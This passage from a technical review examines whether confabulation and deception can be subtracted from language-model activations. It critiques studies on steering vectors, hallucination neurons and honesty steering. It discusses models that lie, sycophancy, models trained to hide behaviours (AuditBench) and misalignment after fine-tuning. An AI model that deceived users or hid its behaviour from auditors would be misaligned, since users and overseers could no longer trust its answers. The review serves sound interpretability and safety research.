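Switching off one of the ten atoms removes the behaviour on one topic but leaves it on the other nine, while switching off all ten removes the behaviour and every topic with it. Examining more atoms doesn't avoid this tradeoff, because each atom contains residue and leakage in fixed proportions.

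Averaging the atoms works much better, because the shared part $q$ adds up and the topics partly cancel. But the researcher needs labels to know which atoms belong together and to weight the topics evenly. The average is in effect a contrast direction, and any wanted computation common to all ten topics would contaminate it.

### Sparse changes instead of sparse activations

Classical guarantees require nearly orthogonal atoms, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, doubt for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Their method avoids the requirement by working with differences. It takes pairs of texts, subtracts one activation from the other, and trains an autoencoder on the results. If the activation is $x = Ac$, where $c$ lists the strengths of all concepts, the concepts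 that are equal in both texts cancel:

$$x' - x = A_V\,(c'_V - c_V)$$

Here $V$ is the set of concepts that differ within at least one pair. Only these concepts have to fit into the model's dimensions, and nobody needs to know which of them changed in which pair.

The guarantee assumes that concepts are linear in the activation, that the columns of $A_V$ are linearly independent, that the changes cover all of the concepts in $V$, and that for any two concepts in $V$, some pairs of texts change one without the other, by amounts that vary continuously. The first three assumptions fix the columns of $A_V$ only up to an arbitrary mixture. Limiting the average number of changes per pair then determines the mixture, because the changes are less sparse along the wrong axes. For example, if $p$ alone, $q$ alone and both together change equally often, an average of 1.33 strengths change per pair along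 the true axes, compared with almost always 2 along $p+q$ and $p-q$.

Unlike independent component analysis, this allows concepts to be correlated, but it still fails if the unwanted component $q$ never changes without a particular wanted one, $p$. If pairs change either $p$ alone or $p$ and $q$ together, the second atom could be $q$ plus any multiple of $p$ without making the changes less sparse, which is the same problem as the contaminated contrast. To protect the computation behind an honest answer, the data would need pairs in which the deception changes but that computation doesn't.

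Joshi and colleagues trained the method on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. The score below is the average correlation between the learned strengths and the concept labels, after matching. GemmaScope is a collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on far more data.

| Data | Sparse shift | GemmaScope | Linear probe, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, constructed | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
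| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large gain on constructed data, where the theory's assumptions hold nearly by design, supports the theory. On TruthfulQA and refusal, the gain is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on sycophancy is clearer, but a probe trained with labels does far better. If the labels measured the component's true strength, a correlation of 0.71 with them would mean that half the component's power remains after subtraction. The labels are only a rough measure of that strength, so the amount remaining could be smaller.

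Joshi and colleagues measured steering mainly by the cosine between a learned atom and the actual difference between two texts that differ in one concept. By this measure too, the method did best where concepts were correlated. But when they gave the autoencoder more atoms than there were changing concepts, the identifiability score fell substantially while steering accuracy rose, so an atom can evidently be good for steering without corresponding to exactly one concept.

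### Can different steering vectors do the same thing?

A steering vector that changes a behaviour seems to show where the behaviour is. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it doesn't. Let $o$ be the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, and $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activation. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

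$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If a nonzero vector $v_0$ lies in the *null space* of $J$, meaning $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ also leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many steering vectors produce the same behaviour.

The algebra is right, but it applies only if such a $v_0$ exists. $J$ has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. $J$ also changes with the prompt, and $v_0$ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the weaker claim that many directions have very little effect.

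They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a contrast from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer. Then they added random vectors at right angles to it and compared how classifiers rated the model's outputs on 100 test prompts. They measured the difference with *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible.

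With ten random vectors per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and stayed below 0.2 for every trait. These averages are about as small as the test could show, since two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by 0.11 on average. With 50 random vectors, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. In a further test on different kinds of prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the higher values to noisier classifiers, but this is unconvincing because $d$ already divides by the spread of the scores.

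### How strong is the evidence?

The random vectors had length 1, but the steering vectors were unscaled differences of means, and the paper doesn't give their lengths. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 6 degrees. Almost any theory predicts that such a small change has little effect.

A second experiment used random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far they moved the next-token scores. A null-space vector would barely move them, but the random vectors moved them 85 to 105% as far as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

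Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They divide the effect of adding a random perpendicular vector by the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one, and get ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. Because the ratios are below 1, they conclude that perpendicular changes are unusually mild. But adding a perpendicular vector of length $L$ moves the activation by $L$, while replacing a vector of length $L$ with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by $\sqrt2\,L$. A model equally sensitive in all directions, and therefore with no null space, would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. Qwen's ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, which allows for some difference in sensitivity, but not for a null space that fills most of the activation.

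Their estimate that it fills most of the activation, 94% in Llama, comes from how activations vary over 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, they can vary along at most 199 independent directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look empty regardless of how later layers use them. Pushing activations along directions in which they seldom vary may also have a large effect.

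Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each contrast with the main direction of variation in the same activations (the first principal component). For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of $-0.54$, yet the outputs they produced scored almost alike, with $d = 0.19$. Suppose the vectors have equal length, the contrast raises the sentiment score by 1 unit, and effects add linearly. The part of the second vector that points backwards along the contrast then lowers the score by 0.54. For the second vector to raise the score by 1 overall, its perpendicular part would have to raise it by 1.54. That part is only 0.84 times as long as the contrast, so it would have to be 1.8 times as effective per unit length. This would be a remarkable coincidence, especially since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. More likely, neither vector changed the sentiment score much. Venkatesh and Kurapath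 write that steering reliably works and plot scores from a strength of zero upwards, but their tables of trait scores only compare steered outputs with each other. A comparison with unsteered outputs would show whether either vector changed the score.

So the experiments don't show that steering vectors are as interchangeable as the title suggests. The logical argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that a successful steering vector may include parts that contribute nothing and that steering experiments alone won't reveal them.

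### Why subtraction needs more than a good steering vector

Such idle parts do no harm as long as researchers only add the vector. They matter when researchers project it out. Let $v$ have length 1 and be the true direction, and let $v_0$ be an idle part at right angles to it, with length $r$ and no effect on later layers. Projecting out $v + v_0$ gives

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h + v_0\cdot h}{1 + r^2}\,(v + v_0)$$

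Later layers respond only to the change along $v$. The correct amount to remove is $v \cdot h$, but this edit removes $(v\cdot h + v_0\cdot h)/(1+r^2)$. The idle part makes no difference to what later layers notice in the vector, but it changes how much of the vector the edit subtracts. For $r = 1$:

| $v\cdot h$ | $v_0\cdot h$ | Correct amount | Amount removed along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
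| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, the activation has no unwanted component, and the edit pushes it hard in the opposite direction. If $v\cdot h$ has a variance of 1 and $v_0 \cdot h$ varies independently with a variance of 100, the error along $v$ has a variance of 25, so leaving the activation unedited would have been much better. If activations have almost no component along $v_0$, the projection removes too little, as in the first row. A steering experiment can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't involve measuring $v_0 \cdot h$.

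Subtracting a component requires weights $w$ to measure its strength and a direction $d$ to subtract in proportion to that strength. Projection uses the same vector for both, while LEACE uses separate ones. Steering experiments test only $d$. If $w$ stays fixed, including a part in $d$ that has no effect on behaviour is harmless, but an error in $w$ makes the size of the edit depend on other content in the activations.

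In sparse autoencoders, the encoder supplies $w$ and the atom supplies $d$, and the encoder is less reliable. Atoms from Nelson and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia matched across runs with an average cosine of 0.81, but the runs shared only 40% of their active atoms. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee is also weaker for the encoder. Their encoder learns to measure changes between two texts, and on those changes its weights for one concept don't respond to any other concept that changes. On a single activation, the same weights also respond to any concept that never changed within a pair and isn't at right angles to them. The guarantee therefore supports adding a learned atom to an activation, but doesn't cover how much of that atom to subtract.

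## Can confabulation be subtracted?

Yocam and colleagues call their method for reducing hallucination Adaptive Activation Cancellation. They present it as a form of noise cancelling, with a table that matches each part of a canceller to a part of their method, so it's a good case for checking whether the analogy holds. (Like most papers on the subject, theirs counts any false answer as a hallucination, which covers more than confabulation.)

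### How close is the method to a noise canceller?

The method edits the 50 entries that its probe links most strongly to false answers. When the probe's confidence $c$ exceeds 0.45, each of these entries $h_j$ becomes

$$h'_j = h_j - 0.9\,c\,\max(h_j - b_j,\; 0)$$

The threshold $b_j$ is the 80th percentile of the entry's values on correct answers. If the threshold is 2, the entry is 5, and the confidence is 0.8, the edit subtracts $0.9 \times 0.8 \times (5 - 2) = 2.16$ and leaves 2.84.

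| Noise canceller | Counterpart in the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Primary input, $s + n$ | Activation at one layer | Nobody can record $s$ or $n$ alone |
| Reference signal | The 50 chosen entries | They are part of the primary input |
| Adaptive weights | Probe weights | They stay fixed after training on labels |
| Step size $\mu$ | The constant 0.9 | It sets how much to subtract, not how fast the weights change |
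| Noise estimate, $w^\top x$ | Excess over the threshold | It isn't a weighted sum of the reference |
| Output, which corrects the weights | Edited activation | It corrects nothing |

The method has no feedback from its output to its weights and doesn't use LMS. Because it also lacks an independent reference, Yocam and colleagues compare it to noise suppression with a single microphone.

This method is probably closest to an audio limiter, which turns down peaks above a set level, combined with a detector that switches it on. Like a limiter, it treats all peaks alike, so if an entry is at 5 because of the question's topic, the edit still subtracts the same 2.16. LEACE uses the other entries to separate the unwanted component from everything else, but this method sets the size of each cut using only one entry and a confidence score.

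Fifty entries may also hold very little of the component. If the probe's 4,096 weights for the largest model were distributed like Gaussian noise, the 50 largest would account for about 8% of the weight vector's squared length. For the smallest model, which has 768 weights, they would account for about 26%.

### Offline edits and live edits

Yocam and colleagues tested the method on OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini and LLaMA 3-8B, which have 164 million, 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used 600 examples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained the probes on half the examples, set the thresholds on a quarter and tested on the remaining quarter.

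They applied the edit offline, by changing stored activations and rerunning the probe on them, and live, by changing the activations at every step while the model generated text. Their main measure, *selectivity*, is the fall in the probe's average confidence on false answers divided by the fall on correct ones.

| Model | Offline fall, false answers | Offline fall, correct answers | Offline selectivity | Live fall, false answers | Live fall, correct answers | Live selectivity |
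|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.026 | 0.007 | 3.48 | −0.007 | 0.028 | −0.26 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.015 | 0.009 | 1.62 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.018 | 0.003 | 5.94 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 1.35 |

The figure of 5.94, presented in the abstract as a result of the live version, comes from the offline one. In the live version, the edit affected correct answers about as much as false ones in Phi-3-mini, and only slightly less than false ones in LLaMA. In OPT, the probe's confidence that the false answers were false rose slightly.

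Even offline, selectivity is a poor measure of how much the edit removed. In LLaMA, the probe's average confidence fell from 0.770 to 0.752 on false answers and from 0.149 to 0.146 on correct ones, leaving about 98% of the gap between them. In OPT, a stricter threshold at the 99th percentile raised selectivity to 8.57 but reduced the fall on false answers to 0.003. In noise-cancelling terms, the offline edit has little leakage because it subtracts almost nothing, and nearly all of the unwanted component remains as residue.

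Some selectivity is also built into the design. The thresholds come from correct answers, so about 80% of correct answers have nothing to subtract at each of the 50 entries. The same probe is also used to choose the entries and to evaluate the result.

### What do the accuracy figures measure?

Yocam and colleagues report that the live edit improved "downstream accuracy" in all three models, while the offline edits left it unchanged. They also report a "hallucination rate", which rises under the live edit in two of the three models. They don't define this rate, but the fractions strongly suggest what it measures.

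| Model | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, live edit | "Hallucination rate", untreated | "Hallucination rate", live edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 104 of 150 | 107 of 150 | 57 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Phi-3-mini | 119 of 150 | 120 of 150 | 59 of 80 | 59 of 80 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 122 of 150 | 123 of 150 | 65 of 80 | 69 of 80 |

The test set has 150 examples, and the accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/150, but the "hallucination rates" are multiples of 1/80. The same table gives the probe's AUC, the share of pairs in which the probe scores the false answer above the correct one. With 80 false and 70 correct answers there are 5,600 pairs, and all the AUC figures match a multiple of 1/5,600 to four decimals. The test set therefore almost certainly had 80 false answers, and the "hallucination rate" is probably the share of them that the probe classified as false.

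On this reading, the accuracy belongs to the probe and not to the language model. The improvement is three, one and one more examples sorted correctly out of 150. It isn't even clear that this is the right direction. An edit that removed the component would make the probe worse at finding false answers, as LEACE does by design. (One detail doesn't fit. In LLaMA the live edit lowered the probe's average confidence on false answers, yet the probe caught more of them. Perhaps Yocam and colleagues retrained the probe on the edited activations.)

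The fractions also suggest a more basic problem, because all three models have exactly 80 false answers. If the labels described what each model had said, such a match would be unlikely, since the models differ nearly fiftyfold in size. The labels evidently come from TruthfulQA itself, which lists correct and incorrect answers to each question. So the probe seems to have learned to recognise false statements that the model was reading. For example, one of the statements that most strongly activated a chosen entry was that all Latin Americans speak Spanish. To reject this claim, a model needs some internal sign that it's false, and that sign may be part of what the edit subtracts.

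A separate test did measure the models' own preferences, as the share of TruthfulQA questions on which a model assigns the true answer a higher probability than any false one. With the live edit, LLaMA's score rose from 29 to 33 questions out of 100. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 questions. Even if four answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

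The other two models each answered one fewer question correctly, with OPT falling from 24 to 23 and Phi-3-mini from 29 to 28. Yocam and colleagues discount these losses because the untreated scores were close to chance, but LLaMA's untreated score was also 29. Across all three models, the net gain was two questions out of 300.

### Does unchanged perplexity show precision?

Yocam and colleagues call the method surgical, and the live edit did no visible harm to general ability. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles. In every model, it was the same to four digits with and without the edit. Scores on 100 general-knowledge questions didn't change either, except that OPT answered one more correctly.

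LLaMA's perplexity was 21.07 with and without the edit, so the average loss per token changed by less than 0.0005. If the edit had altered one token in a hundred, the net change at those tokens would have averaged less than 0.05. The paper doesn't report how often the confidence passed 0.45, so we can't tell from perplexity whether the edit was precise or hardly ever took effect on this text.

The subtraction is useful in that it stays off on ordinary text, where it therefore can't do harm. But that is because of the detector that switches it on. Testing whether the subtraction itself is precise requires cases where it acts, such as correct answers that the probe mistakes for false ones. The closest available evidence is the live selectivity, which is poor.

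### Neurons that predict false answers

Editing individual neurons avoids having to estimate the component. In a transformer's MLP, neuron $j$ has a strength $z_j$ and a fixed output vector $d_j$, and the layer adds $\sum_j z_j d_j$ to the residual stream. Setting $z_j$ to zero subtracts exactly $z_j d_j$. If some neurons produced only confabulation, subtracting it would be easy.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such neurons in six models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever admitting ignorance. For each neuron they computed its share of the layer's output,

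$$\frac{\|z_j d_j\|}{\left\|\sum_i z_i d_i\right\|}$$

separately for the words that contained the answer and for the rest of the response. They then trained a sparse linear classifier to pick out answer words in false responses from everything else, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

Fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained. On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of true and false answers, classifiers based on these neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The classifiers based on the selected neurons also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, five of the models scored between 72 and 97%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, below chance.

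Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' strengths by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of *over-compliance*: accepting a false premise, repeating false information from the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and following harmful instructions. All four tended to increase with the factor, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, as they appear to be from the paper's graphs, switching the neurons off would lower over-compliance by about three points.

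This suggests that the neurons contribute to a readiness to go along with the user, which is different from an error in recalling facts. Much of that readiness is wanted. For example, the test for repeating false information gives the model a passage with an invented fact and asks a question about it. Answering from the passage counts as a failure, but it's the right thing to do when someone asks about the plot of a novel. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough, because reducing hallucination has to be balanced against helpfulness.

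Their selection procedure also limits what one can learn about side effects. They set the number of selected neurons partly by checking that the model still answered trivia questions well with those neurons suppressed, so good trivia accuracy after suppression is partly a result of the selection.

### Does suppressing them reduce false answers?

Three later studies measured the effect of suppression on factual accuracy, and none found a reliable improvement. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, selected neurons separately for six kinds of task, including trivia, law and finance. In three models, setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of false answers by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Tripling their activations changed the rate by less than 0.1 points.

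They also found that the neurons were specific to each task. Across five models, the classifiers' average AUC was 0.78 on the task they were trained for and 0.56 on the others. One classifier trained to detect errors about flaws in computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons associated with errors in one task were associated with correct answers in the other. Some of these comparisons used only a few dozen examples, but such a result is a reason not to use one fixed set of neurons for every task.

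Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, studied four models on medical questions. Their probes detected false answers with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.86, and 500 random neurons from the best layer did almost as well as the best probe. Changing the selected neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on the study's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The researchers also tried the contrast direction and the first principal component. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted edits never differed significantly from the controls. Several combinations had fewer than 50 false answers in the test set, too few to detect a modest effect, but the larger ones gave the same result.

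In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the selected neurons have a causal role. That may be right, although their significance test compares suppression with no edit, not with suppressing random neurons. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to subtract confabulation, because suppressing the neurons made the model less accurate.

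Redundancy among neurons probably explains part of the failure. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma on three datasets, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. A sparse classifier picks one neuron from a group of correlated neurons more or less arbitrarily. If 100 neurons carried equal copies of the component, removing nine would leave 91% of its amplitude and 83% of its power. Removing the whole group would remove more of the component, but also anything else those neurons contribute.

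The choice of test may explain another part. Vankadaru and colleagues used questions with a fixed set of possible answers, as did Vaddi and Vaddi for every task except trivia. If suppressing the neurons makes a model less likely to answer, a test that requires it to choose an option will hardly show this. Cavus and colleagues used open questions but counted an admission of ignorance as a wrong answer. The drop in accuracy they found could mean that the model made more mistakes or that it admitted ignorance more often, and the published figures don't separate the two.

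### Declining to answer as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give a more detailed account of what determines whether a model answers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to approximate its MLP layers using 30 million sparsely active features, which are similar to the atoms of a sparse autoencoder. They traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt, then tested these links by changing the features' strengths in the original model.

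One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about. Given only the start of a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, the model completes it with "pickleball". When a user asks the same question in a conversation, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of such a person. The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. They are active by default in conversations, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

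When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested doubt.

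Confabulation can occur when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-person and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing these features substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline to answer.

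In this example, confabulation looks like an added component. Something in the activations indicates that the model knows the answer when it doesn't, and removing it gives a better response. But the model needs the same features to answer correctly about Jordan. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model declines whenever a familiarity signal is below 0.5, and an edit always subtracts 0.3 from that signal. The model would then decline every question whose signal started below 0.8, including any it could have answered correctly.

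| Question about | Familiarity | Fact stored? | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world-famous athlete | 1.0 | Yes | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| A well-known researcher's papers | 0.6 | No | Invented answer | Declines |
| A fairly well-known athlete | 0.6 | Yes | Correct answer | Declines |
| A stranger | 0.1 | No | Declines | Declines |

The second and third questions are equally familiar, so an edit based on familiarity alone can't stop the invented answer and keep the correct one. Separating them requires another measurement that depends on whether the model has stored the fact. Asking the same question ten times, as Gao and colleagues did, and comparing the answers gives a rough measurement, although a model can also be consistently wrong.

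This account comes from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They changed the features by large amounts compared with the features' normal strengths. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

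Independent work supports the general picture, though. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in other models for known and unknown entities. Steering along them made a model decline questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Steering also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the question. An edit along such a direction can therefore change both whether the model answers and which facts reach the answer.

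### When the fact is missing

If a model never learned a fact, no subtraction can produce it. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers that are equally plausible given everything the model has learned. The edited activation depends only on the original activation and on the edit's fixed parameters, such as thresholds and probe weights, which came from other questions. Neither favours the true answer, so the model will be right with probability $1/k$ however good the edit is.

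The same limit applies to a noise canceller. If the pilot isn't speaking, the best output is silence. For a language model, the equivalent is saying that it doesn't know, but subtraction produces this only if the model has already learned to say it. When the model completed the unfinished sentence about Batkin, it wasn't taking part in a conversation, and its default of declining apparently didn't apply. Removing whatever led to "pickleball" would probably have led to another sport.

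Gao and colleagues found that the neurons they identified predicted false answers even before models were trained as assistants, and that this training changed those neurons relatively little. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' view that a model first learns to guess and later learns to decline. If so, the added component is often the one that makes the model decline, and the model confabulates without it. It is then somewhat misleading to describe confabulation as interference on top of a sound answer.

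Restoring a model's admissions of ignorance can lower its test score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. An edit then makes it decline half of the 400 questions it got wrong and a tenth of those it got right. It now gives 540 correct answers and 200 false ones, and admits ignorance 260 times. The share of its answers that are correct rises from 60% to 73%. But on a test that counts declining as an error, its score falls from 60% to 54%, and an edit that only turns answers into admissions of ignorance can never raise that score. A fair test of subtraction has to count correct answers, false answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

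Subtraction could do more when the model has the fact but still gives a false answer. TruthfulQA should contain many such cases, because a model that repeats a popular myth was often also trained on the correction. This makes it a relatively favourable test for Adaptive Activation Cancellation, but the net gain was two questions in 300. Gao and colleagues' trivia questions are a far less favourable test. A model with a 26% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would fail ten times in a row only about 5% of the time, so for nearly all the questions they labelled as false, the model had little or no access to the right answer.

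For questions of that kind, a detector can achieve as much as subtraction without changing the activations, because a program can withhold or flag an answer whenever the detector's score is high. This method will also stop some correct answers, as subtraction would, but it can't distort the answers it lets through.

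## Can deception be subtracted without damaging honest reasoning?

Deception requires knowledge of the truth, an idea of what the listener believes, and a goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) similarly defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent to mislead a recipient and achieve an objective.

Honest reasoning needs the same abilities as deception. A model that explains a diagnosis honestly represents the diagnosis, estimates what the patient already knows and pursues a goal. Removing any of these abilities would stop some lies but also make honest answers worse. The only thing researchers might safely subtract is whatever leads the model to use these abilities to lie.

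### Added component or switch?

On the additive account, a deceptive activation is the honest one plus something extra, $h = s + u\,q$. On a *gated* account, the model holds the same contents either way, and a switch changes how later layers use them. For a yes-or-no question, let $t$ be 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Let the switch $g$ be 0 for honesty and 1 for deception. A later layer then computes

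$$y = (1 - 2g)\,t$$

and the model answers yes if $y$ is positive. Turning on the switch changes $y$ by $-2t$, so the size of the change is constant but its sign depends on the truth.

Suppose a researcher collects only examples in which the model made a mistake and a user asks whether it did. The true answer is always yes, so the contrast between deceptive and honest examples is exactly −2, as if deception were an added component. Subtracting this contrast adds 2 to $y$.

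| True answer | Mode | $y$ before | $y$ after | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Deceptive | −1 | 1 | Yes (corrected) |
| No | Deceptive | 1 | 3 | Yes (still false) |
| Yes | Honest | 1 | 3 | Yes (still true) |
| No | Honest | −1 | 1 | Yes (now false) |

The edit corrects the lie in the top row but also makes the honest answer in the bottom row false, because the model now says it made a mistake when it did not. Projection also fails, because it sets $y$ to zero in every row and so deletes the answer. With equal numbers of yes and no questions, the contrast would be zero, leaving the researcher nothing to subtract. This is an extreme case of interference correlated with the signal.

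The switch is easier to remove. If $g$ has its own direction, setting it to zero before later layers use it gives the right answer in all four rows. Gated deception therefore doesn't rule out subtraction, but the edit has to be made at the right layer and perhaps at the right token. Such a direction also isn't guaranteed to exist. *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns against assuming that every intentional state has a simple counterpart inside the model, even though refusal seems to have one.

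### Steering a large model towards honesty

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 scenarios to find an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Each scenario gives the model a role and describes how it failed in an earlier session, such as by overlooking a security flaw in a code review. The person affected then asks about the failure. The model answers twice, under prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and trained a linear classifier to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. The honesty direction $v$ is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The boundary $m$ is the reading along $v$ at which the classifier favours neither class.

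Moving an activation up this direction is the same operation as subtracting dishonesty along it. They tried three ways of doing so at layer 26:

- The *uniform* method adds the same vector at every token.
- The *target* method leaves a token alone if its reading $\rho = v \cdot h$ is above $m$, and otherwise raises the reading to a fixed target.
- The *mirror* method also acts only below $m$, but adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)$, so tokens close to the boundary barely move.

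The table shows the results on their own tests (where the model was told to deflect), Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Method | Honesty, own tests (0–100) | Honesty, MASK | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

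With an honest instruction and no steering, the model scores 93 on the paper's own tests, so all the methods recover much of the lost honesty. But the method that scored 81.2% on MASK also lost the most on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the target method lost about 29% of the model's advantage over guessing, while the mirror method lost 6%. On everyday requests, the mirror method's answers beat the unsteered model's about 42% of the time, while those of the other two methods did so about 9% of the time.

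The mirror method's results are good evidence for subtraction. It raised honesty on MASK by 22 points and lowered MMLU scores by about three. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the target method also preserved general ability, though it raised honesty on the paper's own tests only from 31 to 66.

Herbster and colleagues used the same direction in three other settings. One was a version of the party game Among Us, in which two "impostors" have to lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the gain to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. But the target method had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points. Some of the impostors' losses may therefore come from bad play, so 80% is the safer figure.

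The next setting, AuditBench, consists of models trained to hide a particular behaviour, which an automated investigator has to uncover. The investigator succeeded in 83 to 91% of cases with the honesty direction as a tool, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. This is strong evidence because the investigator has to identify the specific behaviour, so a vague confession wouldn't help.

The last setting was a copy of Llama fine-tuned on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics. Fine-tuning lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% (target) or 74.6% (mirror). Fine-tuning also raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 41%, and steering reduced it only to 24% (target) or 21% (mirror). The direction came from the model before fine-tuning and still worked afterwards, but a good deal of the misbehaviour evidently didn't depend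 on it.

### Honesty or a readiness to confess?

In every training scenario, the honest answer admits a failure, so the direction might partly encode confessing. It can't encode only that, because MASK also includes lies about well-known facts, where there is nothing to confess, and the gains there were among the largest. Asking the steered model about failures that never happened would test this directly. MMLU wouldn't reveal false confessions, and neither would a test in which every model has something to hide.

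The results also offer some support for a switch. When Herbster and colleagues edited only the answer tokens, honesty reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they also edited the prompt. They suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the answer begins, which would fit a switch that the model sets while reading. But editing more tokens is also a larger intervention, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

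The edits are also larger than "removing" a component would suggest. At its best setting, the target method moved readings to 36 standard deviations above the honest average. These standard deviations are for averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Honest answers don't normally have such activations, so the method moves activations away from dishonesty and well past those an honest model would have had.

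### Why acting on fewer tokens limits leakage

Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the expected squared change in an activation's readings along other meaningful directions. If an edit adds $e\,v$, the reading along another direction $f$ changes by $e\,(f \cdot v)$. This damage is therefore proportional to $e^2$, so we can compare methods by their average $e^2$ on tokens that needed no edit.

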